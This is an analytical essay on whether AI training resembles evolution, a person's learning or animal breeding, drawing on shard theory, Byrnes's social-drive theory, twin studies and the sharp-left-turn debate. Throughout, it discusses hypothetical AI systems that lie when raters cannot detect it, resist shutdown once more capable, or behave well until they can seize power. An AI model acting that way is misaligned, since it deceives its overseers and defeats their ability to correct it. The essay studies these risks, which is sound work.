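Turner and Pope call their account of this learning *shard theory*. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that past rewards have built up and that becomes active in particular situations. They explain how one might form in a baby:

1. The baby happens to sip some apple juice. An inborn circuit detects the sugar and produces a reward, which strengthens whatever the brain was doing just beforehand. The baby becomes more likely to grab juice when she sees it.
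2. Her brain is also constantly learning to predict what will happen next, so she comes to understand that things exist when she can't see them.
3. One day she turns around, finds the juice behind her and drinks it. The reward strengthens the habit of turning around when she thinks juice is there.
4. Once she can make plans, she favours the ones that she expects to end with juice.

The reward came from sugar on her tongue, but she has learned to want juice, because the reward strengthened the thoughts that led to it, and those were about juice and not her own reward circuit. Turner and Pope think this explains why most people would refuse to have a wire put in their brain to stimulate their reward circuit directly. A similar gap between the reward and the learned value could be good in an AI, since an AI that cared only about its reward signal might seize control of it.

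Friendship could develop in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. This is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke.

The theory also offers an explanation of why people would ruin expensive shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but rarely donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Most of the rewards that taught them to care about children came from children they could see, so the shard is most active when they can see a child.

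But Turner and Pope knew all these facts before they devised the theory, and other theories can explain them too. They admit that they could not have predicted how many people would obey in Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. If the theory is right, developers would not have to write down exactly what an AI should value. Fairly simple rewards at the right times could be enough, though developers would still have to know which rewards to give and when.

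### Inborn drives, and people who lack them

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who specialises in how the brain works, agrees that people learn most of what they want, but he thinks the inborn rewards are much more intricate than Turner and Pope suggest. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a part that genes specify in some detail. The second part supplies the rewards and includes the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the brain's base.

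Byrnes thinks two of these rewards account for much of human kindness (*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, 2026). Sympathy Reward, as he calls it, makes it feel good to think that a friend is happy and bad to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the same response when the other person is thinking about you, so it feels good when people you admire are pleased with you. It also works when you only imagine what they would think, which Byrnes believes is where pride and conscience come from.

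Byrnes (2025) argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* that ordinary rewards would not have this effect. If you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following a rule, he expects the robot to learn to want to be *noticed* following rules, and to break them when nobody is looking. Approval Reward differs because it responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, which nobody else can see.

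The circuit Byrnes proposes is still a hypothesis. His *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* cites experiments on rodents as showing that groups of cells in the hypothalamus can produce inborn social reactions. These experiments make such a circuit plausible, but do not show that people have the one he describes.

Byrnes is interested in certain personality disorders, including psychopathy, because whatever makes most people nice to their friends and family evidently isn't working normally in people who have them. The people he calls sociopaths grow up with the same rules as everyone else and are praised and punished for their behaviour. Many learn what other people consider right. If a capable brain and an ordinary upbringing were enough to produce a conscience, these people should have one.

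This is good evidence that something else is necessary, but not that it is Approval Reward, since someone who felt unusually little fear of punishment might also fail to develop a conscience. Byrnes guesses that about 99% of people are motivated to follow and enforce social norms for their own sake. If so, the human process is very reliable, as Turner and Pope say. But the more reliably people turn out this way, whatever their childhood was like, the more of the result is due to inborn drives rather than teachers.

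Byrnes expects AGI to learn by reinforcement in roughly the way a brain does. Such an AI would have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it there, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Copying only some human drives could also go badly. An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel pleasure, and might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Today's language models show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. Byrnes attributes this to their imitating human writing. He takes no side on whether the behaviour would last in more powerful models, because he doubts that language models will become AGI.

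### Whether kindness was an accident

Yudkowsky and Soares think that human kindness depended on details of our ancestors' lives that AI training will not repeat. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares (2022) argues that many other traits could have done the job that kindness did for our ancestors. Lions, for instance, routinely kill other lions' cubs to have more of their own.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests why evolution made some people really honest, not just honest in appearance. Our ancestors had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out when lying was safe. The genome was also too small to hold a complete guide to lying successfully, so genes that made people care about honesty were a simpler solution. A large neural network has room for a vast number of rules about when to lie, so training could produce an AI that is honest only when honesty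 benefits it.

The problem with this explanation is that a human brain also has plenty of room for such rules. Over decades, most adults learn a good deal about which lies succeed, yet many still feel bad about lies that nobody will discover. The small genome may explain why evolution gave us simple social drives, but not why those drives persist through a lifetime of learning. Turner and Pope want to find out what makes them persist and copy it.

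Turner's main reply is that nobody plans to rerun evolution. Even if a second run would produce creatures with completely different values, developers could study the learning process that evolution happened to build in us, just as the Wright brothers learned from birds without evolving any. This answers the claim that kindness cannot be built, but not the claim that it is unlikely to appear by itself, which is a warning to anyone who assumes that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be nice. Developers would also still have a difficult job, since they may not notice that they have left out an essential ingredient until it matters.

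### How much parents and cultures decide

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, give an example in which teaching seems to determine values. If you raise a child in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, you can predict that the child will come to think so too. They use this example against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that you don't get what you train for. In their view, AI training is more like a person's learning than like evolution, because training and learning both change the network itself, while evolution changes a genome.

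The example supports the view for a moral belief that a whole culture shares, but it shows less about behaviour. Medieval merchants belonged to a church that condemned interest, yet many disguised the interest they charged, for instance as part of the exchange rate between two currencies. If an AI sincerely disapproved of deception but found ways around its own rule, its developer would have only part of what they wanted.

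Parents also seem to have much less influence than a whole culture. Researchers estimate this influence by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins who also grew up together, genes probably account for the difference. The simplest calculation uses the correlation *r* between twins, which is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are always the same:

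$$\text{genes} = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

$$\text{shared upbringing} = 2\,r_{\text{fraternal}} - r_{\text{identical}}$$

The political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing applied this to American twins in 2005. The correlations for party identification were about 0.55 for identical twins and 0.48 for fraternal twins, so genes accounted for 14% of the differences between people and shared upbringing for 41%. Genes mattered more, and upbringing less, for how conservative the twins' opinions were. In the same year, the psychologist Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been when growing up.

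| Trait | Genes | Shared upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| Five main personality traits | about 40% | little |
| Conservative opinions | 43% | 22% |
| Identifying with a party | 14% | 41% |
| Religiousness while growing up | 12% | 56% |
| Religiousness as an adult | 44% | 18% |

The personality figure comes from *The heritability of human values* (Miller, 2022), an evolutionary psychologist's critique of shard theory. Miller also cites a 2015 review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genes accounted for 49% of the differences between people, and the home that twins shared typically made very little difference. He reports that adoption studies, which can compare children who share a home but not their parents' genes, support the same general conclusion.

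So parents have a large effect on how religious their children are while they live at home and which party they later support, but much of the effect on religion fades once they grow up. Parents have little lasting effect on whether a child becomes an anxious or a friendly adult. The influences missing from the table include illness, chance events in the womb and mistakes in filling in the questionnaire, as well as any teaching by other people.

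Miller takes these results as evidence against shard theory, which he thinks treats the newborn mind as close to a blank slate. He adds that the influence of genes often grows with age, though one might expect experience to matter more as people get older. In one study, the influence of genes on how kind and helpful children were rose between the ages of 2 and 7, while the influence of their home fell.

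In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Pope replied that he would have guessed that genes explain about half of the differences in people's values. He thinks genes have this effect by changing what people find rewarding. Byrnes explained how this could make genes matter more with age. Suppose a girl's inborn rewards incline her towards authoritarian politics, but nobody around her holds such views. She will not adopt them as a child, but as an adult she will meet more people and read more books, and is likely to find the ideas that appeal to her. Her politics will then appear largely genetic in a twin study, even though she learned them from experience.

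This is a good reply, so the twin studies don't show that values are unlearned. They are more of a problem for the claim that a teacher can choose which values someone learns, because children with different inborn rewards may learn different values from the same lessons.

But twin studies measure only the causes of differences within the group studied. If everybody in one isolated town learns that lending at interest is wrong, and everybody in another learns that it is fine, a twin study in either town would find no effect of upbringing on this belief, because everyone there agrees. A study of both towns would attribute nearly all of the difference to upbringing. Barnett and his colleagues could therefore be right about cultures even though parents have little effect on personality.

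AI developers are in some ways more like a culture than like parents, since they control almost everything a model learns from. Byrnes points out that they also have powers no parent has. They could trigger an AI's reward signal directly, read its thoughts, and decide whose approval it cares about, whereas parents can't stop their teenagers from coming to admire terrible people.

Even so, Byrnes doubts that choosing an admirable person would be enough. Suppose developers train an AI to want the approval of someone who values honesty. Every time the AI earns that approval, it will have seemed honest, but it won't always have been honest. He expects seeming honest to be easier to learn than being honest. People face the same temptation, yet some become honest. Byrnes thinks his own honesty began with a strong dislike of being confused, which led him to admire people who explain things clearly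 and then to take pride in doing so himself. He hopes to make an AI honest by a similar route, although he admits that the plan seems convoluted and might not be stable.

### Good behaviour without restraint

People also behave well because others can punish them if they don't. Critics of Turner and Pope point out that most people have roughly as much power as those they deal with, and that we treat animals, which have far less power, much worse than we treat each other. Someone who could always win arguments by destroying the other side might never have learned to be kind. An AI far more capable than people could be in that position.

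People with power over others can still be kind to them. Most parents love their babies, despite having almost complete power over them. Some people give up meat for the sake of animals that can't do anything for them in return. But these examples also show that kindness depends heavily on whom a person cares about. Byrnes thinks that inborn circuits respond to faces, voices and touch, and that experience and culture then extend our sympathy further. An AI with a poor copy of these circuits might feel nothing for people, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

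Byrnes argues that laws and institutions cannot be the main reason people behave well, because people have to run them. Police officers could take bribes, judges could collude with them, and soldiers could use their weapons to stop paying taxes. He thinks a society can prevent this only when nearly everyone in these jobs wants to follow the rules anyway and can therefore find and remove the few who don't. As evidence, he notes that giving a corrupt country a good constitution does not make it function like Switzerland.

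That example also shows the limits of inborn drives, since people in corrupt countries presumably have the same drives as the Swiss. Approval Reward makes people follow the norms of those they admire, and those norms may be bad. Widespread good conduct seems to need both these drives and a society with good norms, and a group of AIs would not automatically have either.

Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether kindness can survive a great imbalance of power. He noticed that when tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI might become so good at lying that it could not seriously imagine being caught, and then nothing would stop it from lying. But he also worries about being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. This suggests to him that he is protecting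 his idea of himself as an honest person more than his reputation. He concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the mind develops in the right way.

The historical evidence is hard to interpret. Many rulers with few checks on their power have done terrible things, but Byrnes thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for 30 years. Ruthless people are more likely to seek and win power, so the record of tyrants probably exaggerates how much power corrupts an ordinary person. However, even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who could turn on him, while a sufficiently capable AI might not need anyone.

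A far more capable mind might also be able to change its own values, but shard theory gives a reason to think it would keep them. Turner and Pope imagine a pill that would make you 10% more comfortable with murder. You would refuse it, because you are against murder now and can foresee that taking the pill would lead to more murders. But people accept many changes in their values over a lifetime, and often approve of them. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, which makes people happy to change in ways their friends and heroes would admire. If he is right, the drive that makes people kind also makes their values easier to change, and an AI that shared it might not keep the values it started with.

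One commenter on Byrnes's essay claims to have done something like this deliberately, by imagining the approval of an invented character instead of people in general. The commenter says they used to be unhealthily selfless, but now feel proud of selfish acts and have hardly reacted to the deaths of loved ones. A single anonymous report is weak evidence, but an AI that could edit its own motives might make this kind of change much more thoroughly.

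Defenders of Turner and Pope's approach reply that developers do not have to copy the average person. Choosing the kindest person out of a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no choices' worth of selection, since

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10$$

If so little selection makes a noticeable difference, they argue, the mechanism behind kindness probably has room for improvement. They add that no bird can lift a ton, but airplanes use the same aerodynamic principles to carry far more. However, anyone choosing the kindest of a thousand people by watching them might pick the best actor instead. Engineers understood lift well enough to calculate what a larger wing would carry, and they could test each new airplane before putting passengers in it. Nobody yet understands kindness well enough to make a similar calculation for a mind much more capable than ours.

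## Which biological process AI training resembles

The argument from contraception compares AI training to natural selection, which never got people to care about their genes. The argument from kind people, including shard theory, compares it to learning within one brain, which usually gets people to care about their friends and families. Much of the dispute over alignment is about which comparison to use. Some researchers prefer to compare training to animal breeding.

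| | Training a model | Natural selection | One person's learning | Selective breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | every parameter of the network | a genome, which grows a brain that then learns | connections between neurons | a genome |
| Information in each step | a separate correction for every parameter | usually put at a few bits per generation | changes at many synapses at once, though nobody knows how precise they are | a few bits per generation (keeping one pup in eight is three bits) |
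| Who chooses the target | developers, through data and rewards | nobody | inborn rewards, and partly parents and culture | the breeder |
| What it discards | little during training, but the whole network when developers start a new one from scratch | whatever each animal learned, unless others picked it up | whatever the person forgets | whatever each animal learned |

None of the three processes matches model training in every row of the table. A person's learning comes closest in what it adjusts and how finely. Breeding comes closest in who chooses the target, because breeders and developers decide what to select or reward, while parents can't decide what their child's brain will find rewarding. Natural selection is the weakest match in the table, but the table omits one similarity to AI training: natural selection produced a mind that nobody designed or understood.

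### What selection can reach

Suppose keeping promises to strangers would have helped our ancestors. Selection could encourage this only if a gene variant changed how a brain circuit grew, the circuit changed what people found rewarding, and those rewards led people to keep more promises after years of experience. The only feedback was how many descendants a person left, which also depended on thousands of other things. When a language model breaks a promise in training and gets a low score, gradient descent directly changes the parameters that made it likely to write those words.

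Barnett and colleagues compare this to the difference between training a network and training a program that then trains a network. Someone who adjusts only the program should expect the network's behaviour to surprise them, but those surprises are very weak evidence of how predictable the network would be if they trained it directly.

Natural selection also accumulates information slowly. If one in four offspring survives to breed, the survivors carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about what works. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise estimate that our ancestors gained a handful of bits per generation. That may be too low, since the physicist David MacKay calculated that sexual reproduction, by combining good genes from different parents, can raise the limit to around the square root of the genome's size, or tens of thousands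 of bits for humans. Even so, a training batch of a few million tokens, at a few bits each, contains perhaps a hundred times as much information.

### The genome as training code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes proposed a different way to match biology with AI, using the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man.

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
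|---|---|
| The genome | The code that trains and runs the player |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the player |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained player |

Evolution does not appear in this table, because engineers write the code and so do the job that evolution did for the genome.

Byrnes defined the comparison he rejected by three features. An automatic search finds a second program. The search does the real design work, so the programmers don't understand how the resulting program operates. The second program is the AGI on its own and can think without the search running, just as a person can think without further evolution. He thought AGI might well have two of these features but not all three.

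One of Byrnes's reasons was that engineers have not usually worked by imitating evolution. People who wanted a flapping machine studied wings and air rather than breeding generations of machines. People also wrote every well-known learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks this makes sense because automatic search is best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks. A learning algorithm takes a lot of compute to run, so trying out millions of them would take an enormous amount, and it relies on a few fairly simple principles that people can work out.

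Language models fit the evolution comparison better than this argument suggests. They have all three features, because gradient descent produced their ability to learn from examples in a prompt, without anyone designing it, and their parameters normally stay fixed during use. Byrnes knew that GPT-3 could do something like this kind of learning, but he did not think it would be enough for AGI.

The right mapping depends partly on what AGI turns out to need. If a model can master an unfamiliar job just by reading and practising, with its parameters fixed, then gradient descent is best compared to evolution, and learning from the prompt to a person's learning. If a model has to keep changing its parameters on the job, as a brain changes its synapses, Byrnes's mapping is better.

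Neither mapping implies that alignment is easy. Byrnes wrote in 2021 that he had no idea which kind of AGI would be safer, and that both pose very difficult inner misalignment problems. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he presents the case from human evolution for expecting an AI's abilities to outpace its alignment, but argues that the analogy is not a great one. Yet he agrees with about 90% of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

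### Whether modern life is a new environment or a new upbringing

People who compare AI to evolution often describe our ancestors' world as the training environment and the modern world as deployment, when developers release a finished system. On this account, evolution trained humans on the savannah, and they misbehave in the modern world by using condoms, which prevent the reproduction that evolution selected for.

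Pope (2023) rejects this description in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that each person alive today started with an untrained brain and learned from a world that already contained ice cream and contraception, not from the prehistoric savannah, so our ancestors and modern humans are separate training runs.

If an AI learns to reach red doors in one maze and then heads for red furniture in a new maze, its training has generalised badly. But if a developer trains a new copy of the network from scratch in the new maze and it behaves differently from the old one, nothing has generalised badly, because the two systems simply learned different things. Pope thinks the difference between ancient and modern people is mostly of this second kind.

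Some people did encounter a new option after their minds had formed, though. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it. Most of these women already wanted fewer children, or wanted them later, and the pill helped them do that. It didn't change what they had learned to value in their own lives, and reduced only their genetic fitness, the target of natural selection.

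This suggests that the gap opened between the genome and the brain, as Pope says. He infers that evolution provides no evidence about whether AI will share our values. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" that fitted landmines as hubcaps. Its cars exploded, but he thinks other carmakers can learn nothing from that.

That conclusion is too strong. It would follow if we knew exactly why selection failed to make people care about fitness and knew that AI training has none of the same causes. One likely cause is that selection acted on behaviour and not directly on motives, and the same is true when developers reward an AI for its behaviour. Pope's argument does show that the size of the human failure is a poor guide to the size of any AI failure, because selection shaped people indirectly, through the genome, which added a cause of failure that AI training lacks.

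### Why finer control could make things worse

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent's finer control makes alignment harder. They argue that the small human genome favoured the simple solution of real honesty, while a large network has room for many separate rules about when to lie.

Suppose an AI faces 10,000 kinds of situation in training, and lying would earn a higher score in 300 of them because the people rating it would not notice. Recording which ones takes at most 10,000 bits, one for each kind of situation. At two bits per generation, natural selection would need 5,000 generations, or about 100,000 years, to encode that list in a genome, and by then the situations would have changed. A network with a trillion parameters could easily store the list and could learn it in an afternoon.

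But a network with room for a list of exceptions will not necessarily learn one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, and other researchers think the bias is strong. "Be honest" is a simpler rule than "be honest except in these 300 cases". Whether the network learns the exceptions depends largely on whether anyone rewards them. If raters caught every lie, the simpler rule would also earn more reward.

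Finer control makes the network follow the feedback more closely, including the mistakes in it. Barnett and his colleagues are right that this makes training more predictable for anyone who knows exactly what it rewards, but developers know what they meant to reward, which may differ from what training actually rewards. Our ancestors' neighbours also sometimes rewarded them for undetected lies, but natural selection was too crude to make them lie whenever they could have benefited.

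Yudkowsky and Soares separately object to comparing a language model's training with a child's upbringing. A model first learns by predicting what people will write. Just as an actor can predict what a drunk would say without getting drunk, a model could learn to describe and imitate friendship without becoming anyone's friend. This is a good reason not to treat kind words as proof of kind motives. But it does not show that the motives are absent, and after the model has learned to predict, developers use rewards to train it to act.

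### When selection and gradient descent take the same step

Some people defend the comparison with evolution mathematically. Under certain assumptions, natural selection on average changes a population in the same direction as gradient descent would.

A made-up creature with two inherited traits shows how. Raising the first trait by one unit improves its fitness by 3, and raising the second improves it by 1. The gradient is the direction of steepest improvement, so a gradient step changes the two traits in the ratio 3 to 1. Mutations, by contrast, are random. Suppose each one raises or lowers each trait by one unit, and has a 50% chance of spreading through the population, plus 10 percentage points for every unit of fitness it adds. (Real mutations have a much lower chance.)

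| Change in first trait | Change in second trait | Effect on fitness | Chance of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +4 | 90% |
| +1 | −1 | +2 | 70% |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 30% |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | 10% |

All four mutations are equally common, so the average change is

$$\text{first trait: } \frac{0.9+0.7-0.3-0.1}{4}=0.3 \qquad \text{second trait: } \frac{0.9-0.7+0.3-0.1}{4}=0.1$$

The ratio is again 3 to 1. The same holds for any number of traits, as long as mutations are small and equally likely in every direction, and a mutation's chance of spreading is proportional to its effect on fitness.

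Evolution and gradient descent move in the same direction on average, but gradient descent is far more efficient. A single mutation points in a random direction, and with N traits only about 1/√N of its length lies along the gradient. In a network with a trillion parameters, a random change would therefore achieve about a millionth of what a gradient step of the same size does.

The proof also leaves out a good deal of biology. It assumes that a species never splits in two and that what counts as fit stays the same, even though rivals and prey keep evolving. It omits everything animals learn during their lives or pass on by example.

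Mathematically, natural selection and gradient descent both work by making small changes that improve a score. If rewarding behaviour can leave a motive undetermined in one of them, it can in the other. This similarity does not establish that they will produce similar minds, because selection follows the slope of fitness with respect to genes, while gradient descent follows the slope of error with respect to a network's connections. Some neuroscientists think the brain also learns by roughly a form of gradient descent. If they are right, the same mathematics links AI training to a child's learning just as well as to evolution.

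### Breeding for friendliness

Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape training, and he thinks animal breeding is a better one. He expects that people bred for friendliness and docility would very probably turn out friendly and docile across the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran the breeding programme, he thinks it might fail only at abilities far beyond ours.

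Supporters of this comparison point to dogs. After more than ten thousand years with people, dogs have lower stress hormone levels than wolves and release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces. Dogs are poor at spreading their genes in the wild, but people didn't breed them to do that. On this view, faulting people for not maximising their genetic fitness is as misguided as faulting a sheepdog for being unable to feed itself in a forest.

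Developers also have advantages over breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and cannot put an idea like "what humans want from a companion" into a genome. A language model contains a representation of that idea before anyone trains it to be a good companion. Developers can also choose what to reward, whereas the human brain has fixed rewards, some of which make humiliating or cheating people pleasant.

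A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares replied with the example of tigers. A tiger's orange coat hides it well because deer can't easily tell orange from green. Selection acted on what deer could see, so the coat could evolve a colour that would shock a deer with better eyesight. Developers may similarly fail to see some quality of an AI that will matter later. He also argued that breeders start with a familiar animal that can vary only so much, whereas nobody knows how far an AI's mind could differ from what its behaviour suggests.

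He gave pugs as another example, since breeders wanted flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. But the breathing problems are obvious, and breeders carried on because buyers liked the face. Pugs are therefore a warning about knowingly choosing the wrong target, as an AI company might if flattery sold well.

Laying hens are a better test of what breeders can do about a hidden problem. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs sometimes produced aggressive birds, because a hen can do well by bullying the others in her cage. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole cages by their total output, and within a few generations far fewer hens were dying. The better measure corrected the hens' temperament, but only because people could detect the problem by counting dead hens.

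Dogs have never been in a position to take over from their owners. A dog with superhuman intelligence and the same affections might prefer to replace us with better owners. Dog breeding therefore supports some optimism about AI that developers can still supervise, but it is much weaker evidence about AI that they can't.

### Whether developers can do what evolution could not

The philosopher William MacAskill made a broader objection in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks evolution is a fine way to explain to a layperson that training may not produce what you wanted, but a bad way to judge how hard alignment is. Evolution was not trying to make creatures that would pursue genetic fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers will be trying to do the equivalent, and they can:

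- watch an AI in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail
- shape a single mind in detail as it develops, where evolution could only choose among genomes
- use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of what is happening inside a network
- train against a general desire to gain power or make copies of itself, which evolution often rewarded.

Christiano adds that developers can supervise a new AI's training with another AI that is nearly as capable. He compares evolution to someone who uses today's methods but makes no effort to prevent bad generalisation.

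One defence of the book is that MacAskill misread the role of the analogy. On this reading, the book uses evolution only to show that the link between training and motives is complicated in a single training run. Its much stronger conclusion also relies on the claims that some complications are hard to detect, that fixes tend to be shallow, and that some problems appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. MacAskill's list would then count against those extra claims, not the analogy. Another commenter replied that the book never distinguishes this carefully between one training run and the whole process of development, which seems fair.

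A more serious reply is that developers cannot safely test the situation that matters most, in which an AI has a real chance of seizing power. An AI without that chance may behave well for that reason, and a sufficiently capable AI may recognise a fake chance. Defenders of the book imagine a ruler who thinks his general can't stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army still becomes large enough eventually, and the general's loyalty until then may not predict what he does next.

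Barnett and his colleagues doubt there is such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in a similar position, strong enough to resist control in some ways but not others, and developers could learn from what went wrong in that period. They add that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing them, finding problems and fixing them.

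Developers would get useful warnings from an AI that resists control in small ways, but few from one that waits until it is sure to win. The general might also be loyal, in which case the results of years of tests would have been accurate. MacAskill's objection shows that we cannot infer from evolution's failure how likely developers are to fail, since evolution never tested or corrected anything with a goal in mind. Whether testing will be enough depends on AI and the companies that build it. MacAskill puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 1% and 10%, and considers that enormously important.

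### What would favour one comparison over another

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if developers trained the same AI twice, its preferences might differ each time, much as evolution would probably not produce humans again if it were rerun. By contrast, a culture that condemns lending at interest reliably produces children who condemn it. Researchers could train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their motives. Widely different motives would favour comparing training to evolution, while similar motives would favour comparing it to learning or breeding.

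Some results already suggest that training is fairly regular. In 2018, Felix Draxler and colleagues found that they could gradually change one trained network into another, trained separately on the same task, with almost no loss of performance along the way. In 2022, Luca Moschella and colleagues joined part of one network to part of another, and the combination worked without further training because both had learned similar relationships among their inputs. But these results concern how networks represent things and how well they perform, and networks that are similar in both respects could still have different goals.

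Another test is whether a correction made in one setting carries over to others. Suppose developers train a model in English to stop lying about its mistakes, then question it in Portuguese. If it has also stopped lying in Portuguese, it has probably learned something general, as a person would. If it still lies, it may have the kind of separate patterns that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. If a model behaves well on everything developers measure but has strange habits in areas they never thought to measure, it would look most like the product of a breeding programme.

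Barnett and his colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no predictions that anyone can test on present AI. Tests like these would help to answer that complaint, provided both sides say beforehand what they expect. Testing whether a chatbot is polite to its users would not help, because both sides expect that developers can train a model to be polite. A test is informative when a model could get a higher score by deceiving people and the information available to it strongly suggests that nobody will find out.

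## Whether the speed of human progress predicts a sudden jump in AI

People with brains much like ours were making stone tools 100,000 years ago, and some of their descendants have walked on the Moon. Human genes changed only slightly in between, so natural selection can't have built in the specific skills needed for rocketry. Some alignment researchers infer that an AI's abilities could also suddenly grow far beyond what its training built in, and that it may then stop behaving well.

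Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) describes how such a sharp left turn might happen. He expects some developer's AI to become so good at unfamiliar subjects, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, that it threatens the whole world more or less by itself. It would not need training in its most impressive feats, just as people did not need generations of selection for rocket engineering before they could reach the Moon. He points out that humans sharply broke the trend in what animals can do. With machines, people fly faster and higher than any bird and carry far more.

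Soares thinks alignment would fail at the same moment because experience corrects an AI's beliefs but not its goals. Almost any task trains an AI to think accurately in the same ways, since mistaken beliefs ruin plans in every subject. But an AI with accurate beliefs can have nearly any goal, and no similar process corrects its goals towards the ones its developers want.

He imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games to follow instructions, answer moral questions correctly and let certain characters remove it from play. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable. It still thinks accurately in new situations, but it now understands that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goals, and it starts to resist shutdown.

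A commenter asked why an AI would not master science well before it pursued goals so single-mindedly. Accurate thinking and single-minded pursuit of a goal could have a common basis and still appear at very different times. Matter and energy are equivalent, for example, but creating even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. Anyone who concluded from this equivalence before the industrial revolution that people with more energy would soon create matter would have been badly wrong.

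Soares's prediction is also hard to test in advance. Good results on alignment tests before the turn would not reassure him, because he expects them. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he could not specify the levels.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which won first prize in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Pope argues that culture explains the speed of human progress, and that AI developers have nothing similar left to discover. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the genes reaches the next generation. Once people could teach one another, each generation could pass on part of what it had learned.

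His arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second over a generation of 20 years, or about 6 × 10^8 seconds:

$$2 \times (6\times10^{8}) = 1.2\times10^{9}\ \text{updates}$$

Selection updates the genome once in that time. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what the brain learned, it still passes on

$$\frac{1.2\times10^{9}}{10^{4}} = 120{,}000$$

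updates for every genetic one, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

This treats a brain update as equal to a whole generation of selection. Pope considers that cautious because he thinks brains probably learn more from each update, but the assumption could be wrong by a large factor. If a brain update is worth one bit, culture passes on 120,000 bits per generation. That is 60,000 times what selection adds at two bits per generation, but only about twice MacKay's upper limit for selection in humans, roughly 55,000 bits. History supports Pope better than his arithmetic does. People invented writing only about 250 generations ago, and nobody thinks genetic change since then explains how they got from clay tablets to computers.

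Pope argued that the human jump was so large because evolution had been so wasteful. Brains did about a billion steps of learning for every step of selection, and what they learned was lost at death. An AI developer who copied this would train millions of small networks, delete each one, and use the results only to adjust the starting point of the next batch. Developers don't do this because it would waste money. They put a large share of their computation into a single big network, and Pope doubted that all of OpenAI's work on tuning GPT-4's design had used as much computation as the final training run.

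He also cites a method that did have an inner and an outer loop, with 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

Developers do throw away a trained network when they start a new one from scratch. But if each run uses ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier runs together come to

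$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{1000}+\dots \approx 11\%$$

of the newest. Recovering all of that work would help a little, and would not multiply progress by thousands.

Models lose what they learn in a conversation when it ends, a kind of waste that Pope overlooks. As a crude estimate, if people put a thousand trillion tokens through a model in a year, it would process about 30 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro, though much of that text would be repetitive. An AI that remembered everything useful from its work might therefore improve considerably faster, but this waste is far smaller than the billionfold waste that Pope sees in evolution.

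### How much the human jump counts as evidence

Pope frames his disagreement with Soares in terms of likelihoods. Let H be the claim that powerful search processes have some general tendency to produce sudden leaps in ability. Both sides can agree that a leap in humans was likely if H is true, but they disagree about how likely it was if H is false.

| | Soares's view, according to Pope | Pope's view |
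|---|---|---|
| Chance of the human leap if H is true | about 1 | about 1 |
| Chance of the human leap if H is false | about 0 | about 1 |
| Likelihood ratio | very large | 1 |

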